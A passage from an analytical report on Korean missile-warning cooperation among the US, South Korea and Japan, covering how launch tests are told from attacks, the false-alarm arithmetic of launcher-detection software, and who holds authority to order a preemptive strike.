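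Before the first missile is launched, there is no flight to measure. Better warning might still affect whether a president strikes first, because one who trusts the country's missile defences has more reason to wait.

### Tests, exercises and figures that disagree

The three governments said they had verified the mechanism through tests before activating it. Since June 2024 they have practised together in the Freedom Edge exercise. The fourth Freedom Edge, on 7–11 September 2026, went ahead even though President Trump had ordered the US-South Korean summer exercise cut by half, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan highlight firm 3-way security cooperation* (2026). US Pacific Command said the fourth exercise would include enhanced real-time data sharing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea, U.S., Japan kick off 3-way military exercise* (2026). The public accounts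 don't include how quickly the data moved or how accurate they were.

Before the warning link existed, real launches exposed errors and gaps in Japanese and South Korean reports. In February 2023, South Korea detected two missiles, while Japan first reported at least three and then corrected itself to two. In December 2022, Japan counted one missile and South Korea counted two. In April 2022, neither reported a low-flying test of about 110 kilometres in real time, and the first public report came from US authorities in Guam. Panda, who collected these cases, warned that North Korea learns from wrong announcements which missiles its neighbours struggle to track.

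The link has not ended such differences. For the January 2024 launch, South Korea announced a range of about 1,000 kilometres, while Japan announced at least about 500. The missile was a hypersonic weapon that could fly low and change course, and Japan's radars seem to have lost track of it before it came down. Japan's figure is consistent with a 1,000-kilometre flight, but it was a poor guide to whether the missile could have reached Japan.

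The public may also hear about a launch much later than the militaries do. In June 2026, critics accused the South Korean government of disclosing a North Korean launch late, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026).

### Strains in 2026

The warning exchange appears to have kept working through 2026, but Washington and Seoul fell out over other intelligence. In March the South Korean unification minister, Chung Dong-young, named Kusong as the site of a suspected uranium enrichment plant. Washington treated this as a leak of its intelligence, while Chung said he had used public sources. From early April the United States limited some of the satellite intelligence it gave Seoul, according to The Standard's *US limits intel sharing on North Korea over Seoul comments*. In June it had South Korea's spy agency excluded from a three-way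 meeting on North Korean hacking, Teo (2026) reported in *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*.

South Korean officials disagree about how far the limits went. The military official who spoke to SBS said only missile intelligence was still arriving. The spy agency denied this the next day and said cooperation also continued on conventional forces and other subjects, according to Park Ji-won (2026), *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift*. Another official agreed that the volume of intelligence had dropped but told SBS the wars in Ukraine and Iran had drawn US satellites away.

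Missile warnings continued by either account. The greater danger for Kill Chain is losing the satellite images that help analysts find launchers before they fire. Yoo Seong-ok, a former head of a research institute attached to South Korea's spy agency, estimated that about 80 percent of the country's intelligence on North Korea comes from Washington (The Korea Times, *New spymaster's first task*, 2026).

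SBS also cited analysts who believe that Washington cannot cut off missile data by itself because the exchange involves Japan. The 2014 text gives little support for that, since sharing under it is voluntary and the United States could leave by writing a letter. The stronger protection against a cutoff is probably that a withdrawal would anger Tokyo as well as Seoul.

President Lee Jae Myung replaced both Chung and the spy chief on 23 November. In early December, a senior diplomat said sharing was moving towards normal but was not yet normal, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*.

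Seoul and Tokyo agreed in 2026 to revive joint search-and-rescue drills and discussed a possible agreement to supply each other with fuel, food and ammunition, according to Anews' *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026). The researcher SeungHwan Kim told Felix Kim, in *Japan-South Korea Technology Cooperation Reinforces Trilateral Missile-Tracking Network With U.S*, that AI could speed up decisions by searching satellite images for mobile launcher activity. He described this as part of the upgrade to the US-South Korean command system. Sharing the results with Japan would extend the exchange to launchers that have not yet fired.

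### The argument in South Korea

Some of the opposition is about history. Victims of Japanese forced labour opposed Yoon's rapprochement with Tokyo, and the two governments still disagree over Japan's wartime military brothels and a group of islands that South Korea controls. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense & Security Forum, a Seoul research group, said in the Reuters explainer that the threat had become too serious for such objections, noting that people in Japan were already taking shelter from missiles. The Korea Times' *Intelligence rift with US could become security crisis if not resolved quickly* (2026) reports that Song Seog-jun, an opposition lawmaker who chairs parliament's foreign affairs committee, argues for closer ties with Washington and Tokyo because South Korea still relies heavily on their military intelligence.

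The other worry is that South Korea could be drawn into a conflict between the US and China. Beijing has long alleged that Washington wants radars on allied soil to defend the American homeland. US officials have also signalled that troops in South Korea might operate beyond the peninsula, potentially in a war over Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean audit reveals friction in US alliance as Washington’s priorities shift*. In July 2026 the three countries' military chiefs said their cooperation also mattered for "other regional challenges" (Hwang, 2026, *South Korea, US, Japan military chiefs agree to deepen security cooperation*).

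Defenders can reply that the 2014 arrangement covers only North Korean threats. As a further safeguard, Panda proposed that US staff send the allies finished assessments but not raw satellite data, so that nobody could easily connect South Korean or Japanese missile defences to America's own. This would limit what the allies receive, but not what South Korean radars send. Those radars could presumably track some Chinese missiles too, so keeping such tracks out of the exchange depends on what Seoul chooses to transmit.

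Panda also told Reuters that a permanent mechanism would be harder for a new government in Seoul or Tokyo to disrupt. So far he has been right, since Lee continued Yoon's policy towards Japan. But the difficulty of leaving the link also worries South Koreans who fear a war over Taiwan.

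## How can an attack be told from a test or a satellite launch?

Satellite launches are fairly easy to recognise, because crews spend days preparing a large rocket at a known site, and in 2023 and 2024 North Korea warned shipping beforehand. Missile tests are much harder to tell from an attack. A crew that drives a launcher out to test a missile does nearly everything a crew preparing to attack would do, and the allies may have no reliable way to tell the two apart until the missile is in the air. In calm times, even a good warning system would give far more false alarms of an attack than correct ones.

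Sensors can show what a crew is doing, but its leaders may not yet have decided whether to attack. Hernandez's *Proliferation Pathways to a North Korean Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* quotes a RAND definition of tactical warning, in which an enemy has probably decided to attack but the decision may still be "tentative, conditional, or revocable". A crew could stand beside a raised missile for an hour while Kim Jong Un waits for a reply from Washington. Whether such an attack is close enough to justify a strike is partly a legal question with its own test.

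### Satellite launches

The imagery analyst Nick Hansen studied North Korea's 2006, 2009 and 2012 satellite launches using commercial satellite pictures. According to Hernandez, preparations were visible 10 to 26 days before each launch. Crews had to stack a three-stage rocket on an open pad and then fill it with liquid fuel. Hernandez thought this would take at least a few days even if they skipped some safety steps. North Korea's two launch sites could manage only two launches between them every 10 to 26 days, and an opponent could destroy the rockets on their pads. An analyst who sees such a rocket being assembled can therefore be fairly sure it is not meant for a surprise attack.

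North Korea also gives notice. On 29 May 2023 it told Japan's coast guard that it would launch a satellite between 31 May and 11 June, and that the launch might affect waters in the Yellow Sea, the East China Sea and east of Luzon in the Philippines. Japan probably received the notice because its coast guard coordinates maritime safety information for East Asia, according to Michigan Public (2023). The next day North Korea emailed the same details to the International Maritime Organization, which told Reuters that the email was a courtesy and not a requirement, Park and Yim reported.

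CSIS's *Launch Preparations at Sohae Satellite Launching Station* (2023) describes a commercial image of the site taken on 30 May. The image showed folded-back work stands and several vehicles that might have been carrying fuel or rocket parts, but no rocket on the original pad's launch platform. North Korea launched the next morning, the first day of the window it had announced, and Seoul sent its residents a mistaken alert. For the public, North Korea's notice was a better guide to the timing than the image.

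A launch notice gives a period and a path, so radar crews can quickly see whether a rocket is flying where North Korea said it would. But it covers only one rocket and gives no information about launchers hidden in valleys elsewhere. North Korea could also issue a false notice to make fuel trucks and extra radio traffic look normal, though this would make surprise harder by putting its neighbours on alert. When North Korea gave notice again in May 2024, Japan asked pilots to avoid Okinawa and nearby islands in case Japan fired interceptors, according to Atlas News' *North Korea notifies Japan of satellite launch window* (2024).

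Tokyo warned in 2023 that North Korea's announced satellite launch might really be a ballistic missile test, according to The Jakarta Post's *North Korea informs Japan of upcoming 'satellite launch'* (2023). This matters for sanctions, since UN resolutions ban North Korea from using ballistic missile technology for either purpose, but it matters less for a decision to strike, because neither a test nor a satellite launch is an attack.

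### Tests from mobile launchers

On 26 May 2026, at about 1 p.m., North Korean crews near the west-coast city of Jongju fired several weapons out to sea. The South Korean military first called them unidentified projectiles and later identified a close-range ballistic missile, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). The military was still analysing North Korea's intentions after the weapons had landed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited South Korean media reports that crews had fired different types together, probably to practise evading allied defences. The next day, North Korean state media described the tests and released photographs of Kim Jong Un beside a mobile launcher, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea tests new multi-purpose missile launch system* (2026).

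The location was somewhat reassuring. North Korea had launched missiles from the Jongju area before, in November 2022, according to Oh (2026) of Newspim. Jongju is also more than 250 kilometres from Seoul, and the ballistic missile in the state media photographs was a Hwasong-11D, which had flown only 136 kilometres in an April test. But Kim Jong Un wants the new launchers to join artillery brigades on the border, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026). From there the same missile could reach Seoul, so the launcher's location would no longer reassure analysts.

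The allies sometimes see a test coming. South Korean and US forces had been watching preparations for a launch from the Sondok area on 4 November 2026, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said in a statement relayed by Sputnik's *North Korea Fired Several Missiles Toward Sea of Japan* (2026). The Joint Chiefs did not say how long the forces had been watching.

Even so, the type of missile remained unclear. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum first thought it was the Hwasong-11D, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026). The next day, state media described a test of a new air-defence missile and a drill in which a cruise missile unit struck a mock airfield. Shin then identified the second weapon as a cruise missile, according to a Korean report on the aggregator HeadTopics. A military spokesman said the early data had fitted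 several families of missile. Specialists can disagree about a missile even after it has flown, so an analyst looking at a closed canister on a truck is unlikely to identify the missile inside more reliably.

The mock airfield also shows why tests and wartime drills look so alike. Operational units use some launches to rehearse the attack they would carry out in a war, and a good rehearsal should look like a real attack from above. In September 2022, North Korea trained its tactical nuclear units and launched a ballistic missile with a simulated nuclear warhead, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

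### What the other signs are worth

A sign is useful as a warning only if it appears more often before attacks than before harmless launches. Several obvious signs do badly by this standard.

*Missile type* is one of them, because the short-range missiles that threaten Seoul are also the ones that crews keep testing.

A few launchers leaving their shelters is weak evidence of an attack. North Korea fired about ten missiles on 20 August 2026, according to Newsday's *North Korea fires barrage of missiles toward the sea* (2026), and around a dozen on 29 October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires around dozen short-range ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026). Three launchers with four tubes each could fire a dozen missiles. Fifty launchers leaving shelters in several provinces at once would be much stronger evidence of an attack, although a national exercise could look the same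 for the first hour.

*Fuelling* is a good sign that a launch may be near. Crews cannot leave corrosive liquid fuel in a missile for long, so a crew that fuels one will probably fire it or drain it soon. Solid-fuel missiles, which leave the allies the least time, are not fuelled before launch.

*Warhead handling* could be the best evidence of a nuclear attack, for example if a guarded convoy drove from a storage site to a launcher unit. Analysts would have to know where the storage site is, be watching it that day, and tell a real convoy from a rehearsal with a dummy warhead.

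*Communications* could be even better, since an intercepted order would reveal intent directly. But Hernandez left human sources and intercepted signals out of his analysis because nobody can count on having them. Radio silence is hard to interpret, since crews may keep quiet before an attack, during a drill, or because they have nothing to report.

*Leadership movements* are useful mainly as reassurance. Kim Jong Un is unlikely to start a war while being photographed beside a launcher. His absence means much less, because he missed three of the launches around the start of November 2026. Moving to a bunker with his senior commanders would be a serious warning, but the allies would need to know where he was.

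Troops would probably disperse before a large attack, with units leaving their barracks and artillery moving into firing positions. But soldiers also disperse when they expect to be bombed, and in a crisis, North Korean launcher crews might leave their shelters because they feared Kill Chain.

The *political setting* is a poor guide to whether a launch is an attack, because North Korea often tests missiles at tense moments. Three tests in 2026 came at such moments. On 4 January, North Korea fired missiles as President Lee was due to leave for a summit in Beijing, shortly after the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea fires multiple ballistic missiles toward East Sea*. It fired again in March during the US-South Korean spring exercise, and on 12 September, the day after the Freedom Edge exercise ended, according to The Korea Times'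 *N. Korea fires multiple short-range ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026).

Some launches may have little to do with politics. Lee Choon-geun, a South Korean missile expert, suggested that the frequent tests of 2026 could be a step towards mass production or exports to Russia, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast* (2026).

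### One missile, two kinds of warhead

Even if the allies knew that a crew was about to attack, they might not know which type of warhead its missile carried. In April 2026 North Korea said it had tested cluster warheads, which scatter many small bomblets, on the KN-23 and the Hwasong-11D. 38 North's *Cluster Warhead Tests Underscore the Important Conventional Role of North Korea’s SRBMs* (2026) explained that North Korea needs conventional short-range missiles to hit airbases, ports and command posts, because the allies would control the air. But the Hwasong-11D can also carry a nuclear warhead, and state media said the May tests included a "special mission warhead", according to the Cyprus Mail.

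It can be unclear before launch whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a problem that *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) calls pre-launch warhead ambiguity. It arises partly because a state that wants to deliver both kinds of warhead over similar distances can save a lot of money by developing one missile for both, according to the report's publisher, the Carnegie Endowment (2020). North Korea has gone further with the modular launcher from the May tests, which can fire either 240-millimetre rockets or a Hwasong-11D, so a vehicle that looks like ordinary artillery might be carrying a nuclear missile.

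In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton warned that if China deployed conventional DF-26 missiles during a war and US intelligence mistook them for nuclear ones, Washington would think China had escalated when it had not. He added that mistaking nuclear missiles for conventional ones is also a problem. In Korea, that mistake could lead staff to rank a nuclear launcher below a conventional one because the conventional crew seems closer to firing.

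The ambiguity matters most during a war, when conventional launches are routine. Apart from warhead handling and intercepted orders, few of the signs would show which of the hundreds of launchers had a nuclear warhead. Panda (2024) notes in *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula* that Kim Jong Un has indicated that many of the nuclear-capable short-range systems will go to frontline units, which would put them among the conventional artillery.

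### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose software combines all the available signs and raises an alarm when a launcher deployment looks like the start of an attack. How far to trust the alarm depends on how good the software is and also on how common attacks are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The prior p is the share of deployments that come before an attack. The alarm goes off in a share s of those deployments and a share f of harmless ones. P is the chance that a given alarm is right.

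Suppose 1 in 1,000 deployments leads to an attack, and the software raises an alarm for 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 deployments, 100 would lead to an attack, and the software would catch 95 of them. It would also raise an alarm for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless deployments. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, would be right. A commander who struck on every alarm would hit a crew on exercise about 49 times out of 50.

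If a crisis raises the prior to 10 percent, 100 of every 1,000 deployments lead to an attack. The software catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. About 68 percent of its alarms are now correct, although the software has not changed.

An alarm that is right 2 percent of the time still raises the estimated risk about nineteenfold, which is a good reason to send a drone but not nearly enough to justify firing.

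A second sign with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 27 percent in the calm case and 98 percent in the crisis. As with two sensors checking one vehicle, this holds only if the errors are independent. A single order for an exercise can bring out launchers, escorts and radio traffic together, and software that treats these as separate confirmations will overestimate the chance by a wide margin.

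Images of launchers cannot supply the prior probability of an attack, so it has to come from another source. If an intelligence officer thinks the crisis is milder and sets the prior at 1 percent instead of 10, the same alarm is right 16 percent of the time instead of 68. A president who sees only the final percentage would not know how much of it came from the sensors and how much from the officer's judgment of the politics.

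### Software that has never seen an attack

North Korea has launched many missiles in tests and exercises but has never attacked South Korea with one. Developers can therefore measure how often their software mistakes a harmless launch for an attack, but not how often it would recognise a real attack. Even a program that always answered "test" would have been right about every North Korean missile launch so far. The 95 percent in the example is thus an assumption.

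Developers can train software on simulated attacks, but it learns what the people who wrote the simulations expected. They can also train it on routine activity and have it flag whatever is unusual. Such software would probably have raised an alarm on 26 May 2026, when crews fired a new launcher for the first time, and would probably miss an attack that began like an ordinary drill. Launches by Iranian and Russian crews provide data on real attacks, but those crews were already at war and follow different procedures from North Korean crews.

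A record without attacks is also weaker evidence about the prior than it seems. If n independent deployments have included no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, because at that rate a run of n harmless cases would happen about one time in twenty. APLN's *Coming to Terms with North Korea’s Nuclear Strength* counted 42 missiles launched in tests in 2022. Even if each was a separate deployment, that year's record alone could not rule out a rate of 7 percent. A thousand harmless deployments could not rule out 3 in 1,000, which is three times the prior in the example. The formula also applies only if future deployments resemble past ones, and a war would probably start because something had changed.

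Very low false alarm rates are hard to prove for the same reason. For 95 percent of its alarms in calm times to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 in 20,000 harmless deployments. To show this, developers would need some 60,000 harmless deployments without a false alarm.

Outside researchers have even less evidence. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said in November 2026 that they do not announce every North Korean launch, after a delay in disclosing one on 31 October, according to the news site Insight (2026). The militaries presumably keep fuller records, including of deployments that did not end in a launch.

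### Hidden and staged signs

North Korean commanders can guess what the allies look for. If they hid their preparations well enough that only half of real attacks set off the alarm, the alarm in the crisis example would be right 53 percent of the time instead of 68. The larger loss would be that staff could no longer relax when there was no alarm, because the chance that an unflagged deployment was the start of an attack would rise from 0.6 percent to 5.5 percent.

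Staging false signs would do more to make the alarm unreliable. If crews drove out, raised missiles and went back under cover so often that half of all harmless deployments set off the alarm, only 17 percent of alarms would be correct. The tactic would use up North Korea's fuel and wear out its vehicles, but it would also train its crews. Its main drawback is that the allies might believe a false sign and strike.

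North Korea may cause some false alarms without trying. Its February 2026 Party Congress called for faster deployment of nuclear delivery systems and more short-range missiles, according to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026). More launchers mean more routine driving. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, ten harmless deployments a day would produce, on average, one false alarm every two days.

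The allies have good reason to keep their list of signs secret, because North Korea could more easily hide or fake signs it knew about. After the November launch, the South Korean military spokesman asked for understanding because the military could not reveal its surveillance capabilities. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the "clear signs" on which Kill Chain depends are actually clear.

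### Would a crisis come first?

Many analysts would say this framing exaggerates the problem, because North Korea would not attack without a preceding crisis. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence is crumbling in Korea* (2024) rated a full-scale attack to reunify Korea among the least plausible ways for deterrence to fail in the next decade. It considered war far more likely to start with limited North Korean coercion and escalate after limited allied responses. Eurasia Review's *Why North Korean Nuclear Blackmail Is Unlikely*, a reprint of an East-West Center paper, describes North Korea's nuclear strategy as essentially defensive and argues that its nuclear threats lack credibility unless Seoul and Washington try to topple the regime.

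If that is right, the allies would have days to prepare. They could put drones over the main valleys and bring in more analysts, and leaders could agree in advance on what they would treat as an attack. When a launcher appeared, staff would start from a prior closer to 10 percent than to 1 in 1,000. The argument is strong for a full-scale war, which would be very hard to prepare without anyone noticing.

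Rising tension before a launch is a weaker sign of attack in the limited coercion that the Atlantic Council considers more likely. A single missile fired at a South Korean island or an empty airfield could be the first event in the crisis, with no days of tension before it.

Harmless activity would also look different in a crisis. If crews dispersed for their own safety and the share of harmless deployments that set off the alarm rose from 5 to 20 percent, about 35 percent of alarms would be correct, even with the higher prior. The two sides could also frighten each other. North Korea has said that it would use nuclear weapons if an attack on its leadership or nuclear command seemed imminent, and would do so early in a conflict, according to DGAP, a Berlin think tank. Allied aircraft circling near the border to watch for launchers would help the allies judge North Korea's intentions, but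 North Korean commanders could take the aircraft as a sign of a coming strike.

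## Who can order the strike?

In peacetime, South Korea's president can order South Korean forces to strike a launcher, and no American officer has the authority to stop them. In wartime, once both governments have handed over their forces to Combined Forces Command (CFC), its American commander gives the order, following guidance that Seoul and Washington have agreed on. In either case, a US president could order American forces to strike alone. The rules are less clear when the allies disagree, or when a launcher appears during the transfer of control.

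Five headquarters have a part in the decision, and one American general, currently Xavier Brunson, leads three of them.

| Headquarters | Leader | Takes direction from | Part in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff | South Korean four-star officer | South Korea's president and defence minister | Controls South Korean forces until both governments hand them over |
| Strategic Command | South Korean three-star officer | South Korea's Joint Chiefs | Directs Kill Chain, missile defence and retaliation |
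| CFC | US four-star general with a South Korean deputy | Both governments, by agreement | Controls the forces that both countries assign to it in war |
| US Forces Korea | The same US general | Washington, through the US command for the region | Supports CFC, but can receive orders from Washington alone |
| United Nations Command | The same US general | Washington, through the US Joint Chiefs | Holds allied forces to the 1953 armistice |

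### Peacetime and wartime control

Operational control (OPCON) is narrower than command, which each president always keeps. South Korea gave up OPCON in July 1950, when President Syngman Rhee placed his forces under the American-led United Nations Command. After the armistice, the United States insisted on keeping OPCON, partly to deter North Korea and partly to restrain Rhee, who had tried to obstruct the armistice talks (Work 2022, *No More Delays*). *The Variables of OPCON*, also by Work, calls this the "control rod" logic. The allies gave OPCON to Combined Forces Command (CFC) when they founded it in 1978. In 1994, peacetime OPCON returned to South Korea's Joint Chiefs, while wartime OPCON stayed with CFC, according to the Nautilus Institute's *CFC Command Relationships Orientation*.

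A peacetime order to strike would start with the South Korean president, who is commander in chief, and go through the defence minister to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The American chairman mainly advises, but the South Korean one also commands operations. Even so, *Theater-level Command and Alliance Decision-Making Architecture in Korea*, a 2016 account by Creamer, a US Army colonel, found that the South Korean chairman often put off decisions his American counterpart would make routinely, because he was waiting for guidance from the ministry or the president's office. Against a launcher exposed for ten minutes, that wait could be longer than the time better software saves.

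South Korea's constitution also requires the State Council, a body of 15 to 30 members, to deliberate on declarations of war. It is unclear whether a strike on one launcher would require this deliberation. If it did, the council would need to deliberate well before any launcher appeared.

In wartime the CFC commander could direct South Korean units and suspend their commanders from duty, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but would remain subject to both presidents. The commander receives guidance through the Military Committee, which represents the two militaries equally and decides by agreement, not majority vote. Sensitive questions go to the two defence ministers and, if necessary, to the presidents.

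The full committee can take several hours to assemble in a crisis, even by video, so a smaller standing session handles urgent matters. It has two members, the South Korean chairman and the senior American officer in Korea, who is also the CFC commander. They can confer almost immediately, but both must agree, and if either refuses, CFC has no new instruction to act on. Creamer warns that this requirement can leave CFC paralysed.

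### How control passes

If war became imminent, the U.S. and South Korean presidents would both approve placing forces under Combined Forces Command, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and South Korea Should Focus on Improving Alliance Capabilities*. Commentators usually place this change at DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. Even at that alert level, either government can refuse or hand over only some of its units.

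CFC has no permanently assigned troops. In peacetime and the early part of a crisis, what the allies call Combined Delegated Authority lets its commander prepare designated South Korean forces for war. The daily tasks include joint planning, training, exercises and connecting the two countries' command networks. This authority allows CFC to write a plan for hunting launchers and rehearse it with South Korean crews, but not to order those crews to fire. US forces support the same work under separate American instructions.

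### United Nations Command and the armistice

United Nations Command reports to Washington despite its name, and the UN has distanced itself from the command since 1953. The command no longer leads South Korea's defence. Its main remaining task is to make sure forces on the southern side respect the armistice. After an exchange of fire, it tries to separate the two sides before the fighting spreads.

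One general holds three commands that give him competing duties in a crisis. As head of United Nations Command he must calm the situation, as head of Combined Forces Command (CFC) he must prepare to win a war, and as head of US Forces Korea he may have to evacuate American civilians. North Korea could mistake the evacuation for preparation for an attack.

To pull South Korean troops back, he has to ask CFC to use its delegated authority through the South Korean chairman. Creamer calls this slow and dependent on South Korean compliance. By 2016 the allies had used the procedure only once during or just after a clash, to recover a South Korean ship sunk in a naval battle with the North in 2002.

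South Korea maintains that it needs no ally's consent to defend itself. The command arrangements largely allow this once an attack has happened. The Joint Chiefs control the initial response, and United Nations Command's role begins after troops have defended themselves. In September 2026, a land mine injured South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone. Seoul investigated jointly with United Nations Command, demanded an apology and destroyed the minefield, according to Bahk (2026) in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*.

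Self-defence is harder to claim for a strike before the first launch, because nobody has fired yet. Whether such a strike would still legally count as self-defence is a separate question from who can command it. United Nations Command could object that the strike broke the armistice, but it would need South Korean cooperation to hold back a missile battery.

### Strategic Command

South Korea set up its Strategic Command in October 2024. Before that, the army, navy and air force each managed their own share of Kill Chain, missile defence and retaliation. The plan that War on the Rocks described in 2023 put all three missions under one headquarters below the Joint Chiefs, with the services taking turns to provide its commander. The army would contribute its Hyunmoo missiles. The air force would contribute F-35A fighters, Global Hawk surveillance drones, and Patriot and Cheongung II interceptors,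 and the navy its missile submarines and Aegis destroyers. Surveillance satellites, cyber units and special forces would join later.

The main gain for a launcher hunt is that one staff can compare a missile with a jet. Under the old arrangement, the army's missile command and the air force might each have offered a weapon without knowing what the other had available.

The link with CFC was still unsettled when the plan was published. Some South Korean politicians and officers wanted to keep Strategic Command independent so that Seoul could act quickly, without the United States holding it back for fear of nuclear retaliation. Washington wanted it tied closely to CFC. In the April 2023 Washington Declaration, President Yoon promised to "closely connect" the capabilities and planning of the two commands, and the allies agreed to hold a tabletop exercise with the US Strategic Command, which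 runs America's nuclear forces. Connecting the planning does not settle who gives the order. It is not public which of Strategic Command's missile units would pass to CFC in a war, or when.

### Seoul wants to strike and Washington objects

Before any handover, South Korea's president could order a strike. The Joint Chiefs would pass the order to Strategic Command, and a Hyunmoo battery or an F-35A pilot would carry it out. CFC would not control the battery or the pilot. Its American commander could call the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to object, and Washington could appeal to the president directly.

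Asking Washington first could take too long. In the earlier worked example, the launcher is exposed for ten minutes and the chain takes five, so a five-minute call would use up the whole margin and leave no chance of striking in time. A South Korean president who expected a refusal would have another reason not to call. But firing a missile without warning the Americans could endanger their aircraft in the same airspace, so the military would probably have to give them some notice.

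Washington's best leverage over South Korea is intelligence, and it had already restricted some satellite data in 2026. South Korea's own satellites, drones and radars might be enough if the launcher were already in view, but they would be much less useful for finding the next ten. The United States could also treat the crisis as a matter between the two Koreas and keep its forces out, at least for a time. Creamer lists this option among those the American commander might have to carry out.

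After a handover to CFC, Seoul would have to take its forces back before it could order a strike itself. Creamer considers this its sovereign right, since South Korea delegated the control. There are precedents for ignoring the allied commander. In October 1950 Rhee ordered a South Korean corps to keep advancing across the 38th parallel over the objections of United Nations Command, and in June 1953 he had troops release North Korean prisoners to sabotage the armistice talks. Park Chung-hee took units from allied control without American approval for his coup in 1961, and South Korean leaders removed forces from CFC during the military takeover of 1979–80 and used them to crush protests in Gwangju.

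In each case South Korean soldiers followed South Korean orders. But none of these orders risked nuclear retaliation, and a battery commander who received contradictory instructions from CFC and Seoul might hesitate until the launcher was back under cover. Whether Washington would cut off its data during a crisis is also unclear. Doing so could prevent a South Korean strike, but it could also leave American troops and families in Korea less well defended.

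### Washington wants to strike and Seoul objects

CFC could not carry out this strike either, because neither government can give it orders alone. The US president would have to use American forces outside CFC, through US Forces Korea or the command for the wider region. American officials would still have data from their own satellites but might lose data from South Korean radars and drones, which are closer to the launchers.

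The difficulty would be getting a weapon to the launcher quickly. A jet flying 800 kilometres from western Japan at 15 kilometres a minute needs 53 minutes. Only US aircraft or missiles already in South Korea, or aircraft circling nearby, would have much chance against a launcher that fires within ten minutes. Washington would therefore want to use its South Korean bases at Osan and Kunsan, even though Seoul had just said no. It is unclear whether Seoul could act in time to stop aircraft from taking off, or whether Washington would tell it beforehand.

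South Korea's objection would matter politically even if it had no legal force. South Koreans are the most exposed population, and North Korea would have little reason to spare Seoul just because the South Korean president had objected. South Korea would also have to decide within minutes whether to put its forces under CFC for the war that might follow. If it refused, the United States would fight that war without the command it had built for it.

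In 2026 Washington looked like the more reluctant partner. President Trump cut short an exercise in August to avoid upsetting his relationship with Kim Jong Un, according to Military Times. A different president, or Trump after a test of a missile that could reach the United States, might be less reluctant.

### Both agree, but control is changing hands

Suppose both presidents approve the handover at 6:00, and a drone spots a launcher at 6:02. Strategic Command has the tracking data and a missile ready. The Joint Chiefs were in charge until two minutes ago, and CFC's staff are still confirming which units they now control. Each headquarters could assume that the other will act, or both could fire at the same vehicle. The allies' shared command system, AKJCCS, can show both staffs the same picture, but someone still has to decide which headquarters is responsible for the target.

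Creamer describes a concept the allies agreed in the two-member standing session for a crisis moving so fast that a handover would disrupt operations already under way. The Joint Chiefs would keep running the operation but follow the Military Committee's guidance, so crews would not change commanders in the middle of a strike.

But the agreement was not binding, and some South Korean officials have avoided acknowledging that their chairman would take such guidance. Creamer doubted that Washington would accept an alliance operation that answered to Seoul alone. So the two governments could agree to hit the launcher and still argue about who supervises the strike. It is not public whether the allies have since made the concept a firm rule.

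The Diplomat's *The Military Imperative for OPCON Transfer* (2026) warns that friction during the handover could be "a fatal vulnerability" and says the complicated command structure has repeatedly been identified as a problem in strategic wargames. It doesn't name the games, so it is hard to tell whether they tested launcher strikes. For a single launcher, the allies could remove much of the danger by having whichever headquarters has the track when the handover begins finish the strike. They could also give a field commander authority in advance, but it is unclear how much deliberation that would leave.

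The allies have their best intelligence in this case because they can use both American satellites and South Korean sensors. The danger is that they waste it by sending the request to the wrong commander.

### The transfer timetable

South Korea wants wartime control as well. The allies agreed on a transfer in the mid-2000s. According to The Diplomat's *The Variables of OPCON* (2025), their plans from 2007 to 2014 would have replaced CFC with two separate national commands. In 2014 they dropped the fixed transfer date and set conditions to be met first, and in 2018 they decided to keep CFC but put a South Korean general in charge after the transfer, with an American deputy.

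The transfer requires that South Korea can lead the combined defence, that the alliance can counter North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, and that the security situation suits a stable handover. The allies also test the future command in three stages: initial operational capability, full operational capability and full mission capability. They passed the first stage in 2019 and are now on the second. Voice of America's Korean service reported on 1 December 2026 that the two presidents will set the final date.

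Seoul has aimed for OPCON transfer in 2028, and at times for as early as the end of 2027. President Lee Jae Myung, whose term ends in 2030, says command of the military is part of sovereignty. Brunson told the US Senate in April that the allies had submitted a road map for meeting the conditions no later than the first quarter of 2029, and that "political expediency" should not outpace the conditions, as Bahk reported in *Korea seeks to set OPCON transfer timeline at October security talks* (2026). Seoul's political target may be only months earlier than the road map's date, but the latter depends on passing the tests.

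The August exercise, Ulchi Freedom Shield, was supposed to help with those tests. *Brunson's call for year-round drills short on details*, in The Korea Times, reports that Trump ordered it cut from 11 days to five. Lieutenant General Joe Hilbert, who commands the US Eighth Army in Korea, told Military Times that the live part was halved and that some joint elements became unilateral. The cut matters because CFC can direct troops in peacetime only when the two countries lend them for exercises.

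South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, nevertheless said the allies had completed the readiness assessment for the middle stage during the exercise. That is possible, since a defence ministry official had said beforehand that assessors worked throughout the year. But completing the assessment does not certify the result, and the defence ministers have not announced a certification.

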